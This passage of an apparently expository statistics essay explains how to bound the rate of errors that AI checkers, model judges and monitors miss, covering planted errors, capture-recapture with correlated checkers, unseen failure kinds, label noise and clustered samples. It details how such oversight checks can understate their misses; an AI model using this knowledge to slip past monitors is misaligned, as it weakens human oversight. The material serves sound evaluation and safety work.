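Without the weights, six misses in 3,000 would suggest 196 misses among the 98,000.

If 16 of the 20 real misses are borderline, this design reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 25 misses to 17. It does not reduce the upper bound, because the 1,500 clean outputs from the larger group are compatible with as many as 3 × 62.7, or 188, misses in that group alone.

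The Poisson limits don't apply directly to a sum of weighted counts, because six misses that each stand for 2.67 don't give the same information as one miss that stands for 16. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (Terres, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem at the self-driving car company Waymo. Software picks out possible driving errors from the logs, and people review a sample of them in several tiers. If the first tier reviews a tenth of the events and the second tier reviews half of those passed up to it, each confirmed error counts as 20.

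Terres and colleagues compared three kinds of 90% interval in simulations. With about 11 real events and a low rate of review, the normal interval and the bootstrap interval (based on repeated simulation from the estimates) contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time. They recommend the third kind, which uses the Gamma distribution. It contained the true rate about 97% of the time but could be three times as wide as the bootstrap interval. Its reliability is supported by simulations and a conjecture rather than a proof.

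The Gamma method gets the upper limit by adding one imaginary miss with the largest weight. Here the mean is then 16 + 62.7 = 78.7 and the variance is 6 × 2.67² + 62.7², or about 3,970. The 95th percentile of the Gamma distribution with this mean and variance is about 200 misses, so the miss rate could be as high as 17%. When all the weights are equal, the method gives the ordinary Poisson limit.

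A simple random sample of 3,000 passed outputs would most likely have contained no misses or one, which would have given a bound of 9% or 14%. Concentrating on borderline outputs is a good way to estimate the miss rate or find examples to learn from, but a team that wants a low upper bound has to read many of the outputs the checker was confident about.

Waymo's calculation also assumes that the software flags every real driving error. The people in the later tiers only remove false alarms, so the rate leaves out any errors the software missed. To count those, Waymo would have to also sample the driving that the software did not flag.

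### Planting errors

Testers who plant errors can make as many as they need instead of searching for rare bad items. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of scientific papers by inserting 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine learning conference. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, some reversed a conclusion, and others misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in place and checked that a reviewer could in principle detect each error.

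Two AI models then reviewed the manuscripts. A review counted as catching an error only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong. When simply asked for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors, a miss rate of 88%. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers and figures raised the catch rate to 22.2%. Both are older open-weight models, so these rates are not a guide to the best models of late 2026.

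The results varied widely with the type of error. Given only the text, the model Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, 36% of contradictory numbers and none of the reversed trends. Its miss rate would have been about 48% on a test split evenly between invalid statistical claims and contradictory numbers, and 82% on one split evenly between contradictory numbers and reversed trends. Neither figure can be taken as its miss rate on real papers, because nobody knows the mix of errors in those.

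An upper bound from planted errors therefore covers only errors like the planted ones, in the conditions of the test. Natural errors may well be harder to catch. Each of Alharbi's planted errors contradicted something else in the manuscript, but an author who misunderstands a result may describe it wrongly throughout and leave no contradiction. The choice of errors can also favour the checker. Pixtral-Large proposed the errors in this study and caught more of them than the other model did. A planted error could also be harder to catch than a typical natural one, if the testers made it especially subtle.

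Testers can check how well planted errors represent natural ones by also sampling the outputs that passed. Suppose the checker in the running example catches all 300 planted errors, which gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. If that bound also held for natural errors, the checker, having caught 980 bad outputs, would have missed no more than about 10 among the 98,000 it passed. A random sample of 3,000 passed outputs would then contain two or more misses less than 4% of the time. If testers found two, they would have good reason to think that natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones, and should not apply the 1% bound to real use.

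## Can two checkers show what both of them missed?

Planted errors may be unlike natural ones, and a random sample of passed items may contain hardly any bad ones. A second checker reviewing the same items provides another kind of evidence. The more the errors found by the two checkers overlap, the fewer errors both probably missed.

### Pólya's proofreading estimate

Suppose two proofreaders read the same book. The first finds 30 misprints, the second finds 24, and 20 misprints are found by both. The first reader therefore found 20 of the second reader's 24, or five sixths. If she also found five sixths of all the misprints, the book has 36. Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34, which would leave 2 that neither found.

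The mathematician George Pólya gave the general formula. Pólya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, supposed that a book has M misprints and that the readers notice any given one with probabilities p and q. If they work independently, one can expect them to find about pM and qM misprints, with pqM in common. Setting these equal to the actual counts a, b and c gives

M ≈ (pM × qM) / pqM = ab/c

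Subtracting the a + b − c misprints that the readers found leaves the number that both missed:

(a − c)(b − c) / c

For the two proofreaders this is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2.

The idea is older than Pólya's note. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Deming and Chandra Sekhar published the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate the number of vital events such as births and deaths. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

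The 2 is an estimate, and an upper bound is much higher. If the second reader's 24 misprints are a random selection from all the misprints, then 42 is the largest total that would still give an overlap of 20 or more at least 5% of the time. Both readers may therefore have missed as many as 8.

Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved a guarantee for the formula itself when the readers are independent, but it is too loose to help with a single book. With readers as good as these two, a book would need about 38,000 misprints to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true total 95% of the time. The usual normal approximation suggests that about 40 would be enough.

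### Small overlaps

The estimate divides by c, so it becomes unstable when the readers have few errors in common. Douglas Chapman's correction from 1951 adds one to each count:

M ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

The number missed by both is then (a − c)(b − c) / (c + 1), which is Pólya's formula with c + 1 instead of c in the denominator. The table shows results for two readers who each find 10 errors. The last column assumes independence and uses the method that gave 8 above.

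| Errors in common | Missed by both (Pólya) | Missed by both (Chapman) | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | undefined | 100 | no limit |
| 1 | 81 | 41 | 1,940 |
| 2 | 32 | 21 | 244 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 24 |

One more or one fewer shared error can halve or double the estimate. Chapman's correction makes the estimate less extreme but adds no information, as the last column shows.

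Chapman's formula can also produce an estimate when there is no information about how many errors both checkers missed. Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, had one AI tool audit a paper that another had helped to write. The auditor found 12 problems, none of which the writing tool had noticed. Pólya's formula is undefined here, while Chapman's gives a total of 12, with none missed by both. Calboreanu warns that the confidence interval is extremely wide, but it actually has no upper limit, because a checker that finds nothing gives no indication of what share of the errors the other found.

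With larger counts, the correction works as intended. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched 2,000 prediction markets with a keyword filter, which flagged 49, and a filter based on meaning, which flagged 56, with 30 flagged by both. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 91 (95% interval 78 to 104), so the two filters together missed about 16. The paper doesn't treat 91 as the real total, though, because filters that tend to flag the same markets make the estimate too low.

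### When both checkers find the same errors easy

Pólya called independence between the two readers an essential assumption. It can fail even when they work separately, because some errors are easier to notice than others.

Suppose a book has 50 easy misprints, which each reader notices 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each notices 10% of the time. Each reader finds about 50 misprints, 45 easy and 5 hard. About 41 of these are found by both readers, nearly all of them easy, and each reader finds about 9 that the other misses. Pólya's formula then gives an estimate of 9 × 9 / 41, or about 2, for the number both missed, but the actual number is about 41.

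Errors that neither reader can notice don't affect the calculation, because a, b and c would be the same even if the book contained another thousand such errors.

Even a moderate correlation between two checkers' misses can make the estimate far too low. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors of AI-written text on a benchmark with known answers. Their false alarms on human writing were independent, but their misses on AI writing had a correlation of 0.27. Suppose two checkers with that correlation each miss 10% of 1,000 bad outputs. If their misses were independent, about 10 outputs would get past both checkers. With the correlation, about 34 do, but Pólya's formula gives an estimate of 5.

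The problem gets worse as checkers improve. If each misses only 2%, the same correlation means that both miss about 6 of the 1,000, while the formula gives 0.2. That is 14 times as many as independent checkers would both miss.

### Two language models reviewing the same work

Planting errors lets researchers compare the estimate with the true value. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each reviewed them.

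| | Found by GPT-5.4 | Missed by GPT-5.4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by Claude | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Missed by Claude | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Pólya's formula, applied to the 56, 64 and 35, gives an estimate of 17 errors missed by both models, with a 95% upper bound of about 34. The actual number was 65, nearly twice that bound.

The two models caught 35 of the same errors and found 85 between them, whereas independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have caught about 24 of the same errors and found 96 between them. Song reports that the combined totals in the experiment fell below what independence predicts, even after allowing for some of the 30 pieces being harder than others. Some kinds of error were also hard for both models. Both did best on factual errors, finding roughly half, but found only about a fifth of the omissions.

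A second model still helped. The mixed pair found 85 errors, whereas two Claude sessions found 64. But the difference between the models may not have been the reason, since GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could easily be chance. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only from 85 to 87.

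These counts are rough. A program matched the models' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It could count a finding that named the right line without identifying the error, and it may have missed valid findings in English because the planted errors were described in Korean. The mixed pair's 85 was the highest result across the repeated runs, and the lowest was 67. Still, matching mistakes would have to be very common to explain the gap between 17 and 65.

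### When nobody can count what everyone missed

Without planted errors, it is hard even to find out how wrong the estimate is. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared nine ways of choosing studies for a literature review on the social meaning of gaze. A single researcher, a team of four students and seven language model runs each screened the same 1,131 titles and abstracts.

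The researchers retrieved the full text of a study only if at least one of four of these nine screenings had kept it. They assessed 859 studies in full and judged 316 eligible. Because of the retrieval rule, none of the 316 could have been missed by all nine screenings. No screening found more than 84% of the 316, and the true figures may be lower, because nobody looked for eligible studies among the 209 that all four had excluded. A later model run kept 13 of those 209. After looking at the abstracts again, the researchers thought that two of the 13 should have been read in full.

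The study does show how much the choice of second checker matters:

| Pair | Found by both | Found by one only | Missed by both (Pólya) | Known to be missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher and student team | 212 | 50 and 48 | 11 | 6 |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 | 247 | 14 and 15 | 0.9 | 40 |

The last column is a minimum, so the estimate of 11 for the two human screenings could be about right. The researcher who screened alone also made the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured that screening. For the two runs of GPT-5.4, the estimate is less than one, but they missed at least 40. A repeat run mostly shows how consistent a model is, and a model can miss the same study every time.

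Reading the 209 excluded studies in full, or a random sample of them, would have given direct evidence about what all four screenings missed, without any assumption about independence.

### Do more checkers help?

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect that to happen on less than one item.

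Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 and an average correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, the result is 2.2. Adding more similar models can't raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli finds that shared difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, explains only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. So the models share weaknesses that human disagreement doesn't reveal. But people often disagree on these items, and each model was "wrong" about 30% of the time. The correlation may differ for errors that are clear once someone points them out.

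*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar effect in a panel of ten judges, which carried as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. So using different models reduces the correlation somewhat, but most of it remains.

More readings uncover more errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), twenty readings by models from three families all missed the same 57 of 110 defective items. Forty readings by models from six families reduced that number to 32. The paper does not call the remaining defects undetectable, because a defect with a 5% chance of being caught at each reading will escape twenty independent readings 36% of the time.

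### Making one of the readers random

Pólya's formula works if the two readers work separately and at least one of them is equally likely to catch every error. A random sample meets the second condition because it is as likely to include a hard error as an easy one.

In the running example, the checker caught 980 of 1,000 bad outputs. Suppose people label a random 30,000 of the 100,000 outputs and find 300 bad ones, of which the checker had caught 294. Pólya's formula gives 980 × 300 / 294 = 1,000, which is correct even if some bad outputs are much harder to catch than others. The labels still have to be right, because if people overlook the same bad outputs as the checker, the two checks are no longer independent.

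Without a random sample, as when a company compares its employees' reports with an AI monitor's flags, the estimate is usually too low because checkers tend to find the same errors easy. A high estimate based on a reasonable overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one gives little reassurance. The exception is when checkers have opposite strengths. If one finds only wrong numbers and the other only bad grammar, they have no errors in common and the estimate is far too high.

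### Kinds of error that nobody has seen

Capture-recapture counts individual errors. A developer who can fix a whole class of failures at once may care more about the chance of meeting a new kind. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. The standard estimate comes from a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who credited the idea to Alan Turing. It is

s/n

where s is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

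This works because, when n + 1 test sessions are shuffled, each is equally likely to come last. If each session shows at most one kind of failure, the last session shows a new kind exactly when it shows a kind that occurs only once among all n + 1 sessions. The chance of this is therefore the expected number of kinds that occur only once, divided by n + 1.

Suppose 1,000 test sessions produce 50 failures of 12 kinds, and four of those kinds occur only once. The estimated chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The estimated chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind is 4/50, or 8%.

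Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using s/n to decide when to release software, and describe it as a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user meets a defect that testing didn't reveal. It is conservative on average because, by the shuffling argument, s/n from n observations estimates the chance of something new after n − 1 of them, which is higher than the chance after n by at most 1/n.

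A 95% upper bound must be high enough in 95% of samples, not just on average. The paper's own simulation of 20 equally common bugs shows that s/n isn't:

| Bug encounters | Average estimate | Average true chance of a new bug | Share of samples where the estimate was high enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

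At 25 encounters, the "upper bound" was too low nearly half the time. At 100 encounters, it was high enough 89% of the time, but almost always because there were no bugs left to find. In about 89% of samples of that size, testers have already met all 20 bugs, so the true chance is zero and any estimate is high enough. In the other 11%, at least one bug is still unseen and the true chance is at least 5%. For s/n to reach 5%, five bugs would have to appear exactly once, which almost never happens by then, so the estimate is nearly always too low when a bug is still unseen.

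If no kind has appeared exactly once, s/n is zero no matter how small the sample is, just as the normal approximation gives zero for a test with no misses.

Using it for release decisions raises other difficulties. In the simulation, every observation is an encounter with a bug, so s/n gives the chance that the next encounter is with a new one. To get a figure per user, n must also include the users who encountered no bugs. The records must also show how often each bug occurred. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that public bug archives don't, since people file most defects only once, however many users they affect.

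They also argue that the estimate covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, because no more users can reach a hidden bug than reach the one in front of it. This holds when the bug in front is unseen. But suppose 10% of users meet a crash at sign-in that testers have seen many times, so it adds nothing to s. Once developers fix it, those users can reach new parts of the program, and up to 10% of all users could meet a new bug there.

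### A real upper bound on the unseen

Mathematicians have proved how far s/n can be from the truth. A guarantee by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states and uses, puts the error at no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points with 1,000 observations and 1.6 points with 100,000. With 25 it exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

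A better estimator would not ensure good relative accuracy in every case either. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about how common the different kinds are, no estimator's ratio to the true missing mass is guaranteed to approach one as the sample grows.

An upper bound is easier to get than an accurate estimate. One simple way is to split 1,000 sessions in advance into the first 700 and the last 300, list the kinds of failure seen in the first 700, and count how many of the last 300 show a kind that is not on the list. If none does, the exact binomial method gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the chance that a session shows a kind of failure not seen in the first 700. The chance of a new kind after session 1,000 can't be higher, because the list of known kinds only grows.

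The split has to be fixed beforehand, but developers usually want to look at the results as they go. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an anytime-valid bound on the missing mass, which holds however often developers check the results. It uses the gamblers described earlier, whose winnings from betting on the test results rule out candidate rates. Here each gambler wins a little when a session shows no new kind of failure and loses more when it shows one.

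The chance of seeing a new kind of failure falls during testing, so a gambler who started at the first session, when almost every failure was new, may have lost most of the stake by the time new kinds become rare. The method therefore sets aside part of the money for a new gambler at every session and adds up what all the gamblers have. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the resulting bound was tighter than one based on s/n with a correction for repeated looks, and even tighter than an uncorrected bound that is valid for only one look.

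Li and colleagues let developers decide what counts as a new kind of failure. A developer might treat a failure as already seen if an existing fix would prevent it. This choice greatly affects the bound. With broad categories such as "data loss", new kinds soon stop appearing and the bound falls quickly, but the next case of data loss may have a cause nobody has dealt with.

The method also requires a label for whether each session contained a failure. Li and colleagues show how to replace some of the expensive labels with a cheap AI judge without losing the guarantee, but the guarantee still applies to failures as defined by the expensive labels. If those labels come from people who can't recognise some kind of failure, it is never counted, even if it occurs in every session.

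## When is a correctly computed bound still wrong?

The formulas assume that the labels behind the count of misses are correct, that the outputs in a sample are unrelated, and that the tester didn't pick the reported bound from among several. If any of these assumptions is false, the bound can be several times too low, even if the arithmetic is right, the tester stopped on schedule, and the test items resemble those in real use.

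### Errors in the labels

Suppose people read a random 3,000 of the 98,000 outputs that the checker passed in the running example. On average, the sample contains 0.6 bad outputs. If the readers wrongly call 0.5% of good outputs bad, they will report about 15 false misses. Taken at face value, 15 misses in 3,000 outputs imply 490 misses among all the passed outputs and a miss rate of 33%, while the true rate is 2%.

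In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. Let f be the true false omission rate, s the share of bad outputs that the readers recognise (their sensitivity), and a the share of good outputs that they wrongly call bad (one minus their specificity). The readers' reports include both real misses and false alarms, so

reported rate = f × s + (1 − f) × a

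f = (reported rate − a) / (s − a)

If s is 80% and a is 0.5%, then 18 reported misses in 3,000, or 0.6%, give a corrected rate of 0.13%. This figure is very uncertain because most of the reports are false alarms. If testers measured a by counting 5 false alarms on 1,000 good outputs, the 95% interval for a runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.55%. Twelve reports instead of 18 would give a negative rate. Having an expert reread the reported misses and discard the false alarms is simpler, and it takes little time when there are only 18.

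Readers make the upper bound too low when they mistake bad outputs for good ones, and rereading the reports doesn't find these mistakes. If the expert confirms none of the reports, the upper bound on the rate of *recognised* misses is 0.1%. But if the readers recognise only 80% of bad outputs, the false omission rate could be as high as 0.1%/0.8, or 0.125%.

The readers' 80% sensitivity is also an estimate. If it comes from a test in which they recognised 40 of 50 known bad outputs, the 97.5% lower confidence bound on their true sensitivity is about 66%. Dividing the 97.5% upper bound on the rate of recognised misses, 0.123%, by this figure gives an upper bound of 0.19% on the false omission rate. The upper bound on the miss rate rises from 9% to 16%.

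The 50 known bad outputs should be ones that the checker passed, because errors the checker missed may also be harder for people to recognise. The problem is worst when the same tool does the work and the labelling. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which a classifier finds vulnerable code, another program repairs it, and the classifier then checks the repairs. Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerable pieces of code, the classifier recognises 80% of them, and 90% of the attempted repairs work. The classifier sends 800 pieces for repair, and 720 repairs succeed. Of the 80 that fail, the classifier recognises 64 and misses 16. The system therefore appears to have fixed 736 of 800, or 92%, but it has fixed only 720 of the original 1,000, or 72%.

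Mezzi and colleagues point to two software library studies that used automated labels because there was too much code to check by hand. Later researchers found that the results of both studies were largely incorrect.

Some items have no correct label. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a scan may be illegible or a document may contradict itself. Lonkar recommends having two people label each critical item independently, keeping both labels with the final decision, and flagging ambiguous items. Testers can then calculate the bound twice, once counting the ambiguous items as misses and once counting them as good. If the two bounds lead to different decisions, the definition of a miss needs more work.

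### Model judges as labellers

Language models can label far more outputs than people can, but their raw counts are biased in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. This judge would accept 60% of the answers from a model that is right 50% of the time, and 84% from a model that is right 90% of the time.

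Lee and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction, with an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. Applied to misses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − f)² × a(1 − a)/g + f² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s − a)²

Here q is the share of n outputs that the judge calls bad, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad outputs that people labelled to measure the judge's errors. Since judge labels are easy to get, n can be so large that the first term almost disappears. The precision then depends on the human labels. In one of the paper's examples, it takes about 200 human labels to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, and an interval near that width is no use for a rate near 0.1%.

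They also show how to divide the human labels between good and bad items to make the interval as short as possible. For f = 0.1%, a = 0.5% and s = 80%, the formula above implies labelling about 176 good outputs for every bad one. That split is a poor choice for an upper bound on rare misses, because it gives hardly any evidence about how many bad outputs the judge overlooks.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, present a test for showing that a model's failure rate is below some limit. It relies on a large set of judge labels and uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. They prove that, in large samples, this test beats using the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. This condition is very strict when failures are rare. If the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.5%, even a judge that catches every failure must wrongly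 flag fewer than about 0.5% of good outputs to improve on the human labels alone.

Feng and colleagues' simulations used a much easier limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They describe the test's 5% limit on false certification as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. With a handful of labelled failures, that term could be larger than the 5%. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, and suggest exact bounds as a future improvement.

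Corrected estimates also become unstable when the judge is poor. The divisor s − a, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies errors in the other numbers, so at J = 0.1 a one-point error in the judge's false-alarm rate changes the estimate by about ten points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

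| Method | Estimated advantage of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' results with the same set of error rates gave a worse answer than not correcting them. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, giving a poor judge less weight. It got the direction of the difference right, but its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J, with an interval, for each model being judged, and weakening the claim if J is low or differs between models.

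A high J does not guarantee a useful correction when misses are rare. The human readers above had a J of about 0.8, but the correction was still useless because they raised more false alarms than there were misses.

A model judge is probably more useful for finding misses that people then confirm. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would flag about 506 of the 98,000 passed outputs, including 16 of the 20 real misses, and people could read all 506. If they also knew with 97.5% confidence that the judge flags at least 66% of misses, the 16 confirmed ones would give an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate, compared with 9% from a clean random sample of 3,000. But the 66% has to hold for errors the checker missed, and a judge with the same weaknesses as the checker could flag a much smaller share of them.

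### Related trials

Even with perfect labels, 3,000 outputs may provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials if they come from, say, 100 conversations with 30 outputs each. A checker that misses one bad output in a conversation may well miss the next, because the topic, user and style are the same. If the correlation between misses in the same conversation is 0.1, then when one output is a miss, every other output in that conversation has about a 10% chance of being a miss, even if misses are very rare overall.

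The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the resulting loss of precision the design effect. For groups of m items with correlation ρ, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Each item contributes its own variance, plus a share from its correlation with each of the m − 1 other items in its group. With m = 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Dividing 3,000 by 3.9 gives an effective sample size of about 770, which raises the upper bound after no observed misses from 0.10% to about 0.39%.

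Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, cautions that an effective sample size matches the variance only approximately, so a bound computed from it isn't exactly guaranteed. For a sample with no misses, though, this bound is close to the worst case. If the true rate is 0.39%, 3,000 outputs contain about 12 misses on average. A sample with no misses is most likely when misses are concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and a correlation of 0.1 allows about four per affected conversation. On average, about three conversations would then be affected, with a 5% chance that none are. Any other pattern with the same correlation affects more conversations. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of such data, the bound would be only 0.22%.

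Finding the correlation is harder, since a sample with no misses gives no evidence about it. Borrowing a figure from a more common outcome is risky, because the correlation for rare misses may be lower or higher. In a collection of documents that Noonan analysed, 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent ones for estimating the median of a score, but to 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. In a set of reading-comprehension questions, a model's scores had almost no correlation within paragraphs, but whether a score was in the top tenth had a correlation of 0.064.

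Testers who don't know the correlation can count each conversation as a single trial. If 100 conversations contain no misses, at most 2.95% of conversations contain one, and the share of outputs that are misses can't be higher than that. A better remedy is to take fewer outputs from each of more conversations, as these bounds for 3,000 outputs with no misses show:

| Sample | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
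| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 outputs from each of 100 conversations | 0.39% | 1.5% | 2.95% |
| 10 from each of 300 | 0.19% | 0.55% | 0.99% |
| 3 from each of 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 1 from each of 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Unequal groups make the loss larger, because a long conversation contains many related pairs. The m in the formula is then the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of outputs. If half of the 100 conversations contribute 10 outputs each and half contribute 50 each, m is 43 instead of 30, and the bound rises to 0.52%.

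Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from language models. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much precision as 407 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

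Correlated trials can also make a bound from a safety test wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, which takes 299 trials with no harmful response. This calculation assumes roughly independent trials. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten similar ones with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as 274 independent requests, which is fewer than the 299 needed.

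The usual remedy in benchmark studies, which Miller recommends, is a clustered standard error. It estimates the correlation within each group by multiplying together deviations from the average. With no misses, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is also zero, as in the normal approximation. The method is also unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal 5% error rate has an actual error rate of 8–12%.

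Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, had only eight groups. AI reviewers looked for defects in eight code files, three times each. One version of the system made 178 claims, and a model acting as scorer judged none of them wrong. Kwon calculated an upper limit of about 2.1% but declined to cite it as a bound on the real error rate, because claims about the same file are related. (Kwon attributes the 2.1% to the rule of three, which gives 1.7%. The higher figure matches the upper end of a two-sided exact interval.)

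That was the right decision. If the claims were spread evenly over the files and had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 57 independent claims, and the one-sided bound would be 5%. Counting each file as one trial gives 31%. The labels add further doubt. Kwon tested the scorer on 12 true claims that had been altered to make them false, and it rejected all 12. A scorer that misses 22% of wrong claims would still reject all 12 about 5% of the time.

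Repeated runs also made one of Kwon's comparisons look stronger than it was. One version of the system found a planted defect in 22 of 24 reviews, and another found it in 14 of 24. The p-value is 0.017 if the reviews are treated as independent, but 0.0625 if the file is treated as the unit. Each combination of file and system was reviewed three times, and in 21 of the 32 combinations the three reviews either all found the defect or all missed it. Kwon estimates that settling whether the two versions differ would take 12 to 25 files.

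### Several bounds at once

A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so a report with many such bounds is likely to contain at least one that is. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each kind of critical error in reading financial documents, such as a wrong amount, a wrong account number or a payment recorded as a receipt. With seven kinds of error and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 35%, or about 30% if the results were independent.

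The Bonferroni method divides the 5% among the bounds before testing, as in the earlier examples that combined two bounds. Each of seven bounds gets 5%/7, or 0.71%. The constant 3 in the rule of three then becomes −ln(0.0071), or 4.9, so showing that an error rate is at most 0.1% takes about 4,940 clean trials for each kind of error instead of 2,995. The method works even if the results are related. The number of clean trials needed per bound grows slowly as bounds are added. With 100 bounds, each needs only about two and a half times as many as a single bound would.

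The two bounds don't have to share the 5% chance of error equally. Suppose testers check 300 items of one kind and 3,000 of another and find no misses. Giving each bound 2.5% produces upper limits of 1.22% and 0.12% on the miss rates. Giving 4% to the smaller sample and 1% to the larger produces 1.07% and 0.15%. Either division is valid if the testers choose it before they see the results.

Some decisions don't need the correction. Suppose a company will approve a system only if all seven bounds are below their limits. If one of the true rates is over its limit, the company can wrongly approve the system only if the bound for that rate is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The company does need the correction if it approves each kind of document separately, or if it publishes the seven bounds and says that all of them hold with 95% confidence.

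The allowances for different faults multiply. If readers recognise 80% of bad outputs and find no misses in the 3,000 outputs from 100 conversations, and the result is one of seven bounds in a report, the upper bound on the false omission rate is roughly 4.9/770/0.8, or 0.8%. This is eight times the simple figure of 0.10%. The corresponding ceiling on the miss rate is about 45% instead of 9%.

Reporting only the best of several results makes a false bound more likely, just as reporting all of them does. Suppose a team tests ten checkers, each on its own 300 bad items, and every checker has a true miss rate just over 1%. Each has a 4.9% chance of missing nothing, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. If the team picks that checker and reports the usual 95% confidence bound of 0.99%, the claim is false. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by ten gives a valid bound of 1.75%.

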